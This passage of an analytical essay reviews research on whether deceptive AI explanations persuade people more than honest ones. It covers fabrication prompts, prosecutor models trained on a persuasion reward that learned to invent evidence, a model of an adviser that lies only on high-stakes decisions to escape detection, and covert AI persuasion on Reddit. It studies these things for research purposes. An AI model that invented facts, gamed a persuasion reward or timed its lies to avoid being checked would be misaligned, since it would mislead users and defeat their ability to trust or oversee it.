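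The inequality also assumes that an argument works equally well whoever makes it. That assumption fails if readers know that the persuader may invent facts. A perfectly rational reader would then ignore a claim such as "a government survey found this", because the persuader could make it whether or not the survey existed. The judges who questioned GPT-4 about stories knew it might be lying, and its lies mostly failed. Participants in the headline experiment learned about the deception only at the end.

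Even with a skilled persuader and an unsuspecting reader, the freedom to invent facts is sure to make a persuader at least as convincing as an honest one only if both argue for the same conclusion. The experiments compare arguments for a false conclusion with arguments for a true one. An honest argument that Canberra is Australia's capital doesn't help someone arguing for Sydney, so neither persuader can use all of the other's arguments.

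### One question argued four ways

The difference is easier to see with all four combinations:

| | Invention forbidden | Invention permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **True conclusion: Canberra** | "The federal parliament has met in Canberra since 1927." | "The constitution names Canberra as the capital." |
| **False conclusion: Sydney** | "Australia's oldest parliament meets in Sydney, which has over ten times Canberra's population." | "The constitution names Sydney as the capital." |

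Both statements about the constitution are false. It doesn't name a city as the seat of government, and it requires the seat to be at least 100 miles from Sydney. A reader who knows nothing about Australia should find the two inventions equally convincing, because they differ only in the city's name. Inventing facts can therefore make a false case as convincing as a true one, but something else has to make it more convincing. The false case might have an advantage, for example, if the real evidence is dull or complicated and the invented evidence is not.

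Let T₀ and T₁ be the persuasive strength of the true case without and with invention, and F₀ and F₁ the same for the false case. The argument from freedom to invent supports T₁ ≥ T₀ and F₁ ≥ F₀. A deceptive advantage over a strictly honest persuader requires F₁ > T₀, and

F₁ − T₀ = (F₁ − F₀) − (T₀ − F₀).

Inventing facts can make a false case more persuasive, but the true case starts with an advantage because real evidence supports it. Deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones only if the gain from invention is larger than that advantage.

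The conspiracy experiments give rough values for standard GPT-4o, in points of belief: 11.0 for T₀, 12.9 for T₁, 4.6 for F₀ and 11.9 for F₁. Freedom to invent facts added 7.3 points to the false case, slightly more than the true case's head start of 6.4. Some of that gain arose because GPT-4o, when told to be accurate, refused in some conversations to argue for the conspiracy at all.

In the quiz and most of the conspiracy experiments, the persuader for the truth was also free to invent facts. The relevant comparison there is between F₁ and T₁, so freedom to invent can give deception an advantage only if it helps the false side more than the true side, and by enough to overcome the true side's head start.

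### Written arguments with invented facts

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, compared arguments written with and without permission to invent facts. Five Claude models each wrote arguments of about 250 words for two opposing claims on each of 28 topics, such as whether to regulate emotional AI companions. The models were given four prompts. Three were for a compelling case, the rhetoric of an expert writer, and logical reasoning. The fourth, called "Deceptive", allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated it again.

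The deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall, although each prompt's effect varied by model. The evidence for this ranking is fairly weak. Only three people rated each argument, and most of them changed their view by one point or not at all. The significance tests that Anthropic describes compare models and human writers, not prompts.

The deceptive prompt both allowed the model to invent facts and steered it towards statistics and sources. Anthropic found that evidence and logical reasoning worked better than rhetorical and emotional language, even when the evidence was inaccurate, so the prompt may have been more persuasive because it produced more evidence, not because the evidence was false. A fair test needs another prompt that asks for as many facts but requires them to be real.

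The claims were opinions, so the experiment compared ways of arguing for the same conclusion. It supports the sound part of the argument, that inventing facts can strengthen a case, but it could not compare arguments for true conclusions with arguments for false ones. Only the control condition had plainly false conclusions. There, Claude 2 argued against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed anyone's mind.

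### Why persuasive models made more false claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of persuasion, with 19 models and three experiments. It counts 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people. British adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

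The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the models' messages, and a version of it with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted claims rated above 50 as accurate. On a sample of messages, the ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

Telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies tested. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, also found that models persuaded mainly with relevant facts and evidence. A model became much less persuasive when they told it not to use factual claims, according to *Political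 persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both studies.

Asking for more facts also made the claims less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the researchers asked for information, compared with 78% when they used other prompts. But the request for information also raised the number of claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25. That works out to roughly 15 accurate claims (62% of 25) instead of 8 (78% of 10). The more persuasive conversations therefore contained about twice as many true claims as well as many more false ones, so the drop in accuracy does not show that the false claims did the persuading.

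A model that has to produce more facts than it reliably knows may fill the gap with errors. Accuracy would then fall as a side effect of producing more information, even if false claims were no more persuasive than true ones. The researchers state that the pattern fits either explanation. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert similarly said that neither this study nor the one by Lin and colleagues claims that inaccurate information is more persuasive.

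Persuasion and accuracy did not always move in opposite directions, either. The table shows how each changed, in percentage points:

| Change to the model | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama models: sending the reply predicted to persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models: training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
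| Open models with identical chat training: ten times the computing power | +1.8 | +5.0 |

Among models that the researchers had given the same chat training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The correlation between persuasion and inaccuracy therefore depends on what makes one model more persuasive than another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose researchers led the study, summarised this part of it under the heading "More persuasive models made more inaccurate claims". The heading is true of several of the study's comparisons, but not of the comparison by model size.

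### A separate test of deliberate invention

The study also included the test missing from Anthropic's. In one prompt, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, to persuade with high-quality facts and evidence. In the other, they told it to act as "an unscrupulous canvasser" and make up information and research findings whenever these would be more persuasive than the truth. Both prompts called for information, so they differed mainly in whether the model was allowed to make it up.

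Permission to invent facts did not make the AI more persuasive. Among about 3,600 people, the deceptive prompt was 0.7 points less persuasive than the other prompt, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points less to 0.3 points more. Any benefit was probably tiny compared with the study's average effect of 9.4 points.

This is good evidence that telling this model to deceive did not make it more persuasive, but weak evidence about the effect of false claims themselves, because the instruction barely changed what Llama wrote. About 27% of its claims were inaccurate under the deceptive prompt and about 25% under the other, a difference of 2.5 percentage points, or half an extra false claim in a conversation with 20 claims. If each false claim raised persuasion by 0.6 points and each true one by 0.3, the total would rise by only about 0.15 points, too little for even this experiment to detect.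 The test also lacked an accurate version for comparison, since the "honest" version made nearly as many false claims as the deceptive one.

The researchers then looked across all the conditions in each experiment, to see whether the number of false claims predicted persuasion once they allowed for the total number of claims. In the third experiment, the result was

persuasion = constant + 0.31N − 0.30M,

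where N is the average number of claims in a conversation and M the number that were inaccurate. An accurate claim went with 0.31 points of extra persuasion, and an inaccurate one with only 0.01. The coefficient for inaccurate claims was negative in all four of their analyses, significantly so in two.

These figures compare whole conditions, so they don't isolate the effect of adding a false claim to a conversation. A model that gets its facts wrong may be less persuasive for other reasons. This is most likely in the first experiment, which had the largest negative coefficient and included some very small models. Only 40% of the smallest model's claims were accurate. Still, if falsehoods were unusually persuasive, at least one of the four analyses might have shown it.

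The conspiracy experiments point the same way. Of the three newer models that agreed to promote conspiracies, Claude Opus 4.6 invented least and persuaded most:

| Model arguing for a conspiracy | False claims | Rise in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 82% | 20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16.1 points |

Three models that differ in many ways cannot establish a trend, but Costello and colleagues found something similar within a single model. Belief rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, compared with 11.9 points overall. A persuader can be quite persuasive using facts that are true but misleading. GPT-4o may therefore have become less persuasive under the accuracy instruction partly because it added caveats or argued less forcefully, not only because it made fewer false claims.

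### Political opinions and factual beliefs

Hackenburg and colleagues measured support for policies such as building high-speed rail between distant British cities rather than expanding local transport. There is no settled answer on whether such policies are right, so the study cannot compare honest explanations with deceptive ones.

Opinions are also an indirect measure of whether people believed a false claim. Someone might believe an invented figure about the cost of a rail line and still support the line because they care more about regional equality, so the results would not show that the deception had worked. Someone else might reject the figure but change their mind because the conversation made them think about commuters, and the results would wrongly suggest that the figure had persuaded them.

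Invention is probably also less useful in political arguments, because there is usually enough real evidence on both sides of a policy question to make a strong case. Someone arguing that Sydney is Australia's capital has much less real evidence to use. So although Llama did not gain from inventing facts on political issues, invention might still help a persuader defend a factual falsehood. However, people can sometimes reject a factual falsehood because they know the answer, and they can't reject a policy opinion that way.

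### Models that learn to invent

Telling a model to deceive may not show how much invention could help, because the model may not know which inventions work, but training can teach it. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made inventions easier to identify. The prosecutor argued for conviction over three rounds to another AI model acting as the juror, and was rewarded almost entirely for raising the juror's stated probability of conviction.

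With jurors who started at 10%, the prosecutors increased their fabricated claims from about one per case to more than six after 100 training steps. The smaller model's average effect on the juror rose from 49 to 86 percentage points. The prosecutors fabricated more often when they trained against these sceptical jurors than neutral ones.

Wei and colleagues separately analyzed 8,800 trial conversations, accounting for differences between cases, prompts and models. False information was among the tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts, but some legitimate tactics, including appeals to logic, were also associated with them. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was legitimate, so the models could learn whichever tactics were easiest to find.

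These results support the argument from freedom to invent in its limited form, since the prosecutors always argued for conviction. But the juror was a language model, and a fabrication that convinces it might not convince a person. When Anthropic used its own, much older models to score arguments, the scores did not correlate well with human judgments of persuasiveness.

Some of the fabrications were mistakes rather than lies. Wei and colleagues showed the prosecutor models some of the fabricated claims and asked whether they were true. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising the same fabrications, and they made more errors when asked in the middle of the case than outside it. Rewarding persuasion alone can therefore produce mistaken explanations as well as deceptive ones.

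## Repeated advice from an adviser that sometimes deceives

A user who catches an adviser inventing facts can trust it less next time. Most experiments so far gave participants little chance to do this, because they used the AI only once or never learned whether it had been right. People who use the same chatbot every week might learn from its mistakes and stop believing its false arguments, or a long run of good answers might make them easier to deceive later.

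What users can learn about an adviser depends on how often they find out the right answer. With full feedback, the user finds out after every decision. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) models this as a cycle in which the user decides alone, sees the AI's advice and revises the decision, finds out whether each was right, and adjusts their trust. With partial feedback, the user learns the right answer only sometimes, as when a patient gets a second opinion on one diagnosis in ten. With no feedback, the user can judge the adviser only by what they already know.

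### How quickly a careful user could learn

Suppose an honest adviser is right 95% of the time and a deceptive one 90%, because it slips in an occasional lie. A user starts out 10% sure that the adviser is deceptive, which is odds of 1 to 9, and learns the truth after every answer. A right answer is slightly more likely to come from an honest adviser, so each one multiplies the odds of deception by 0.90/0.95. After 20 right answers in a row, the odds are

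(1/9) × (0.90/0.95)²⁰ ≈ 0.038,

which is a suspicion of about 3.6%. Then the adviser gets one wrong. A wrong answer is twice as likely from the deceptive adviser (10% against 5%), so the odds double and suspicion rises to about 7%. The user is still less suspicious than at the start, and 13 more right answers will cancel out the error.

This user is reasoning correctly. Honest advisers also make mistakes, so one wrong answer is weak evidence of bad intent. If the adviser really is deceptive, each answer adds an average of

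0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) ≈ 0.021

to the log-odds of deception. Suspicion has to rise by 2.2 on that scale to get from 10% to 50%, which takes roughly 106 answers, about 11 of them wrong. With less feedback it takes much longer:

| What the user finds out | Answers before suspicion reaches about 50% |
|---|---|
| The truth after every answer | 106 |
| The truth after one answer in ten, picked at random | 1,060 |
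| Only whether the advice matches their own answer | 2,400 |
| Nothing | Never |

The third row is based on a hypothetical user who answers two-option questions, is right 70% of the time, and makes errors unrelated to the adviser's. That user would agree with the honest adviser 68% of the time and with the deceptive one 66% of the time, a gap few people would notice.

An adviser that is right only half the time is far easier to catch than one that rarely deceives. If people learned whether each answer was correct, their suspicion would reach 50% after about three answers. Experiments with a very unreliable adviser therefore give people a much easier task than spotting rare deception.

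The direction of an adviser's errors can be better evidence of deception than their number, because lies usually serve somebody's purpose and honest mistakes should fall on both sides of a question. If a chatbot makes five errors in comparing two pension funds, the probability that all five favour the fund its owner sells by chance is only 1 in 32. But to notice the pattern, the user has to find all five errors and think to compare them.

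### Saving lies for important decisions

The example assumes that lies occur at random, but a deceiver can choose when to lie. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Advisers can show that they are reliable only through their actions, so they benefit from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel also describes when they benefit from using that reputation to deceive.

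A simple inequality shows the trade-off, though it leaves out most of Sobel's theory. Let g be what the adviser gains from a successful lie, V the value of staying trusted, and q the chance that the user discovers the lie. Lying pays when

g > qV.

On small decisions g is small, so the adviser gains more by being honest. On a large enough decision it gains more by lying, even if the lie ends the relationship. Lying is also more advantageous when the relationship is nearly over, because V is then low, and when nobody checks, because q is then zero. The AI does not have to plan this itself, since a company could instruct its chatbot to be accurate about everything except the company's own products.

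Lies that target important decisions can do far more damage without making the adviser look less accurate. Suppose a user follows advice on 95 decisions worth £10 each and five worth £1,000 each, and loses the full amount whenever the advice is wrong:

| Adviser | Right answers out of 100 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with 5% random errors | 95 | £300 |
| Deceptive, with 10% of answers wrong at random | 90 | £595 |
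| Deceptive, lying on all five large decisions and otherwise like the honest adviser | 90 | £5,050 |

The two deceptive advisers have the same accuracy, but one costs the user more than eight times as much as the other.

Right answers on small decisions can't help a user tell an honest adviser from one that lies only when the stakes are high, because both behave the same way on those decisions. If the user starts with a 10% suspicion that the adviser lies selectively, it should still be 10% after 20 right answers, and the chance of wrong advice on the next large decision is 14.5%. A user who assumes that lies are random would put that chance at about 5%. For a user who considers selective lying, a single error on a large decision raises suspicion from 10% to 69%, but only after the user has lost the money.

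### When people find out the truth

Jones and colleagues tested whether an adviser's record changes how much people follow its advice. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

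In one of the experiments, which used GPT-4.5 and 420 students, the fifth conversation was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Their average confidence was 95%. Some students saw the right answer after each conversation and others never did. About half of the students held conversations, and the following shares of them gave up their right answer:

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Truth revealed each time | Truth never revealed |
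|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The adviser's final falsehood succeeded 29 percentage points more often when students could see that its earlier advice had been right than when they had no feedback, and 27 points less often when they could see that it had been wrong. With around 50 students in each group, both differences are roughly three standard errors from zero. Without feedback, the adviser's earlier record made no significant difference.

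Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in an AI and lose more trust when they see errors than they gain from good advice. Their first two experiments fit this view. Students were unsure of the final answer, with an average confidence of just over 20%, and an always-right adviser persuaded them 95% of the time with feedback and 90% without. But with rates that high, trust had almost no room to grow. It had more room among the confident students in the table, and a good record seems to have increased their trust a lot.

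In the worked example, four right answers would lower suspicion only from 10% to about 8%. The students had better evidence than that, because the adviser had corrected them on two of the four questions when they were confidently wrong. Those corrections are good evidence that the adviser is competent, but they don't show that it will be honest next time.

The adviser's track record mattered even when the adviser gave no reasons. Other students saw only a one-line hint. When they received feedback, 25% followed a wrong hint after four right ones, compared with 6% after four wrong ones. People can therefore learn that a source is usually right without weighing its arguments or feeling rapport with it.

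People seem to rely more on an AI's record than on a person's. In a later experiment with full feedback, GPT-5 changed people's final answers 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right on half the questions. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect software to behave more consistently than humans, or that the human advisers explained even the right answers too poorly to get credit for them.

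The adviser's behavior can change over a session, as can the student's willingness to believe it. When the researchers assigned the AI a false position, it gave in to the participant in 1.9% of first conversations and 13.3% of fifth conversations, perhaps because models follow instructions less well as a conversation gets longer. GPT-5 never gave in during 702 conversations, so newer models may not have this weakness.

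### How slowly trust recovers

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) ran a 60-round betting game to see what happens after an adviser's errors stop. In each round, participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers beforehand.

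Normally the AI was right about 70% of the time and was more confident when it was right. For some participants, the researchers inserted a run of confident wrong answers after the tenth round, and then the AI went back to normal.

| Confident errors in a row | Average bet up to round 40 | Average bet after round 40 | Winnings from round 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
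| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

One error had no statistically significant effect on bets. Five errors lowered bets by about 1.4 cents from the same people's earlier level, and bets had not recovered after 25 normal rounds. People's ability to judge whether the AI was right recovered better than their bets did. After nine errors, they judged correctly 72% of the time up to round 40 and 84% of the time afterward, compared with 92% throughout for people who had seen no such errors.

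This slow recovery of trust may be rational. In the earlier Bayesian example, it would take 64 right answers to cancel out five errors, and these participants saw only 45 more rounds. But the AI had become as reliable as before, so people who bet cautiously on it won less. Exposing a deceptive adviser can therefore lead people to keep undervaluing its advice after it becomes honest.

The distrust also spread to other subjects. When the AI made confident errors only on mathematics or only on trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that subject and 0.5 cents on the other. An AI that lied about one subject would therefore lose some trust on others too, if users found out.

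Dhuliawala and colleagues tested errors made by a simulated AI that gave no arguments and did not try to deceive. To a user who discovers it, a confident lie looks much like such an error, but a deceptive chatbot could also try to explain the lie away, which the simulated AI could not do.

### When nobody reveals the truth

Without feedback, the students in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues followed the adviser on the final question 90% of the time if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time, and 89% if it had always been wrong. They followed the less accurate advisers about as often despite having some sense of the errors. When asked afterwards how often the adviser had been incorrect, they gave the always-right one 3.0 on a seven-point scale and each of the others 4.0.

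The experiment with confident students had a similar result. In the first four conversations without feedback, the adviser changed students' minds 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Students often resisted one false claim but were no more skeptical of the next.

By contrast, in Liu and colleagues' paid quiz, acceptance of Claude's advice fell by about 1.0 percentage point with each question and acceptance of DeepSeek's by 0.8, even though participants learned the correct answers only at the end. Acceptance of human advice did not change. Claude's lead over the human persuaders therefore shrank from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth.

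Most of the decline was in acceptance of wrong answers. Acceptance of Claude's wrong answers fell by 1.6 percentage points per question, from roughly 53% on the first question to 39% on the tenth. Acceptance of its right answers fell by only 0.5 points per question, which could be chance. DeepSeek's results were similar.

A general loss of trust would explain only part of this difference. If Claude had lost all its influence on the trivia and illusion questions, acceptance of its right answers would have dropped by about 14 points and acceptance of its wrong ones by about 20. A general loss of trust should therefore have made acceptance of wrong answers fall a little faster, but it fell more than three times as fast. Boredom with the AI's style is also an incomplete explanation, because both models repeated their rhetorical habits more than humans did when defending right and wrong answers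 alike.

The more likely reason is that quiz takers already knew many of the answers, so they could catch some of the lies themselves. After quiz takers had kept a right answer with at least 80% confidence while Claude argued against it, their acceptance of its advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. For human persuaders, the fall was from 60.0% to 59.1%. This comparison is exploratory and nobody randomised who had such an experience, but like the GPT-5 result, it suggests that people hold an AI's record against it more than a human's.

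The students had no such clue, because the researchers chose the first four questions so that each student had been confidently right on two and confidently wrong on two. An always-right adviser and an always-wrong one therefore each disagreed with the student twice. This made the test of feedback cleaner, but it also removed a signal that people who know something about a subject would normally have.

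In *When AI Persuades* (2026), average trust ratings fell less, from 4.9 to 4.5, over a series of tasks with mostly misleading explanations. Trust in each task depended mainly on whether that task's explanation was misleading, and much less on what had come before.

### Whether experience protects people

Liu and colleagues take the decline in their quiz as a sign that people may develop some natural resistance to AI persuasion as they become familiar with it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies ideas from staff vetting to AI, argues instead that users may over-trust a model that is right most of the time and so miss a very damaging lie.

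Experiments support both positions because they concern different advisers. Experience protects people when lies are common and people can recognise them from feedback or their own knowledge. A good record makes a lie more effective when people can see that earlier answers were right but cannot check the current one before acting on it. When people don't learn whether earlier answers were right, neither effect is likely, and the always-wrong adviser is as persuasive as the always-right one.

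The second position is better supported for an adviser that rarely lies. The advisers that people learned to resist were wrong at least half the time. None of these experiments tested an adviser that was right 95% of the time and lied about something important. By the Bayesian calculation, even a perfectly rational user would struggle to catch an adviser that was right 90% of the time. In the closest test, 67% of students gave up a right answer after four conversations with an honest adviser.

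Partial feedback could be worse than none if it covers only minor decisions. A user can check a chatbot's answer about a train time the same day, but may need decades to test its advice on a pension. The user then sees a long record of honest answers on small matters but cannot check the answer on the large one. Jones, Liu and Dhuliawala and their colleagues did not test this situation, because they revealed the truth either after every answer or only at the end.

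Feedback can also be too imprecise to help. A chess player finds out who won but not always which suggested move caused a loss. Banovic, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied chess advisers in *Being Trustworthy is Not Enough* and concluded that an untrustworthy AI can deceive its users and gain their trust.

Someone who can check only a few of an AI's answers should therefore pick mainly important ones, and pick them unpredictably. Checking more answers about minor matters, such as train times, would do little to deter a deceiver, because the chance of discovery would still be close to zero on the decisions where it gains most from lying.

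## How far laboratory results apply to ordinary use

Few participants in these experiments could check an answer outside the study. Jones and colleagues told their participants not to use Google or textbooks, and excluded one who admitted consulting other sources. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pension at home can search the web, ask a second chatbot or ignore the answer. These differences affect both how strongly a deceptive explanation persuades its reader and how often people read one.

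### Why experiments may overstate persuasion

Banning participants from searching should help deceptive explanations more than honest ones, because a search that supports an honest explanation will often contradict a deceptive one. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people could search freely while they answered six factual questions with help from GPT-4.1. The chatbot's answer was wrong half the time, though nobody had optimised it to mislead. A button on each page opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded the sites people visited.

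People still depended heavily on the chatbot. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a correct final answer were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Eighty-two participants opened at least one ordinary website for every question, while 63 never opened any. Participants checked right answers about as often as wrong ones, so wrong answers don't seem to have looked suspicious. Consulting other AI tools was associated with slightly better answers, but visiting more websites was not.

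These questions were unusually hard to check, because Yazan and colleagues chose subjects on which sources conflict and gave the chatbot the misleading answer most common in search results. But Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found something similar with medical questions. Their participants had links and a Google panel beside the AI's answer, yet those shown no confidence scores accepted about half of the wrong answers and just over 80% of the right ones.

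Searching can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which people who searched for information about false or misleading news articles became 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true. Neither chatbot study had a group without access to search, so the studies can't show how much searching helped. Banning searches in an experiment probably exaggerates the effect of deception, but less than it would if, in ordinary use, people always searched and found good sources.

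In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said that high-stakes subjects prompt them to double-check an AI's answers. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they checked material for a university essay but not simple facts or things that did not affect them. These are self-reports, but they suggest that results from a low-stakes trivia quiz overstate how easily a chatbot could mislead someone about a medical treatment. The quiz may be quite realistic for the many small questions people ask every day.

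People can still be persuaded when they have something to lose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book with an AI's help and could later swap it for $1 in cash. When the AI steered them towards sponsored books, 61.2% picked one, far more than when the sponsored books merely appeared first.

Most of these studies recruited people who earn money by completing online tasks and have a reason to read what the researchers show them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared paid participants from Prolific with people who had clicked on a social media advertisement. Both groups discussed politics with a chatbot, and the researchers judged from the transcripts that the Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage.

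An experiment that shows everyone an explanation also measures its effect on people who would never have asked for it. It leaves out the choice to look, which may depend on what someone already believes. One study of AI fact-checking tested both forced and voluntary exposure.

### AI fact-checks by default and by choice

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023; final version in *PNAS*, December 2024) reports an experiment with 2,159 Americans that began in March 2023. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it.

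The researchers told ChatGPT 3.5 that they had seen each headline's claim that day and asked whether it was likely to be true. Some participants saw its answer under every headline, and others had to click a button to see it. A control group saw only the headlines. A year later, the researchers added a group who saw fact-checks written by a person.

ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, confirming three, calling four false and expressing uncertainty about 13. The table compares people who saw every answer with the control group, and gives the differences that were statistically significant, in percentage points:

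| Headline and ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Share who believed it | Share who would share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | – | +11.1 |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.8 | – |
| True, unsure | 13 | – | – |
| False, called false | 18 | – | – |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |

ChatGPT's wrong verdicts lowered belief in true headlines, while its correct verdicts on false headlines had no clear effect. This is only weak evidence that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones. The wrong verdicts were errors rather than deliberate deception, they covered only four headlines, and people may have had more room to lose belief in those four true headlines than in the 18 false ones. ChatGPT also never called a false headline true, so the study could not test how people respond to an argument for a false story.

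Uncertain answers pose a problem that does not appear in experiments with clear-cut explanations. ChatGPT often wrote that a story was possible but that it had no information about it. Readers may have taken such answers as partial support for the two false headlines.

Overall, ChatGPT's answers did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. The researchers scored this ability, which they call discernment, as the share of true headlines a person believed minus the share of false ones. Seeing every ChatGPT answer lowered discernment by 4.5 points, which could be chance, while seeing human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. This does not show that people trust humans more, because the human fact-checks were always right and included information on whether the publisher was reliable, whereas ChatGPT gave a correct verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines.

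When people could choose whether to look at the fact-checks, they split into two groups, much like the participants who could search in the study by Yazan and colleagues. About half looked at nearly every fact-check, averaging 37 of 40, and the rest looked at seven or eight. Participants believed false headlines 29 points more often when they looked at the fact-check than when they didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly called the headline false.

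Belief in false headlines was 29 points higher when people looked at the accurate fact-checks, but the study's other results show that most of this difference must come from people choosing for themselves when to look. Participants in the belief group looked at 54% of the fact-checks. If looking had raised belief in false headlines by 29 points, their discernment would have been about 15 points lower than the control group's. It was only 0.3 points lower, and the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about 5.5 points.

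DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some people had made up their minds before they looked, and wanted to confirm their beliefs or see whether the AI was wrong. An explanation that people seek out for these reasons may change fewer minds than one that researchers show everyone.

### Why experiments may understate persuasion

About half of the AI's advice was deceptive in both the main experiment and the paid quiz, which gave people more chances to grow wary. Current chatbots are right much more often, so people may be less likely to doubt an occasional falsehood. When Yazan and colleagues looked for questions that a chatbot would get wrong, newer models could answer most of those that earlier models had missed.

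Participants may have been more suspicious than ordinary chatbot users because they were warned. The consent form used by Jones and colleagues told students that the experiment involved some deception, and the quiz takers knew their partner might not be helpful. An ordinary chatbot doesn't warn people before misleading them. In July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested political persuasion by a GPT-5.6 model on 1,500 people in Britain and found that disclosing the model's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. According to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning before the conversation also helps somewhat. A similar warning made little difference in *Just the Facts*, where the AI was arguing for the truth, so suspicion may matter more when an argument has weak points to find.

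A single explanation of a few sentences from GPT-3 is probably less persuasive than a conversation, but many people accept the first answer they get. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, participants could question the chatbot, but the most common number of messages they sent was zero.

A chatbot's tone can also affect how readily people agree with it. Some participants in that study used a friendlier version of the chatbot, which used emojis and greeted each question with "Amazing question!" Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high, although their accuracy was not significantly lower. The explanations in the headline experiment did not have this friendly tone.

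The main results on news headlines come from GPT-3, a 2020 model. In PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, DeVerna calls the version of ChatGPT in his study outdated. In the conspiracy experiments, newer models were more persuasive whether they argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Old experiments therefore probably understate how persuasive deceptive explanations can be today, though the advantage of deceptive explanations over honest ones may not have grown. Newer models also make fewer mistakes and sometimes refuse to deceive, so people may encounter false explanations less often.

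### The Reddit experiment

A field experiment avoids most of these problems because people don't know they are in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran one on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta".

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 posts. According to their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 405B wrote 16 drafts of each reply, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher read it before it went online. For some posts, the models also received the author's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from earlier posts. A third set of replies came from a version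 of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas.

| Source of the comment | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, given only the post | 17% |
| AI, also given personal details | 18% |
| AI trained on winning comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The human figure is not a fair control because it covers all direct replies to posts, including careless ones, while each AI reply was chosen over 15 others. Still, AI replies with personal details earned deltas at a higher rate than 98% of the forum's most successful users, so weak human replies cannot explain the whole gap.

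The researchers also dropped 583 posts that had since disappeared, more than half the total. If these were spread evenly across the three conditions and none had led to a delta, the first two AI rates would fall to about 8%, still nearly three times the human rate. The Decoder reported 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, which gives a similar rate of 7.7%, although the comment total seems to include further replies in the same threads.

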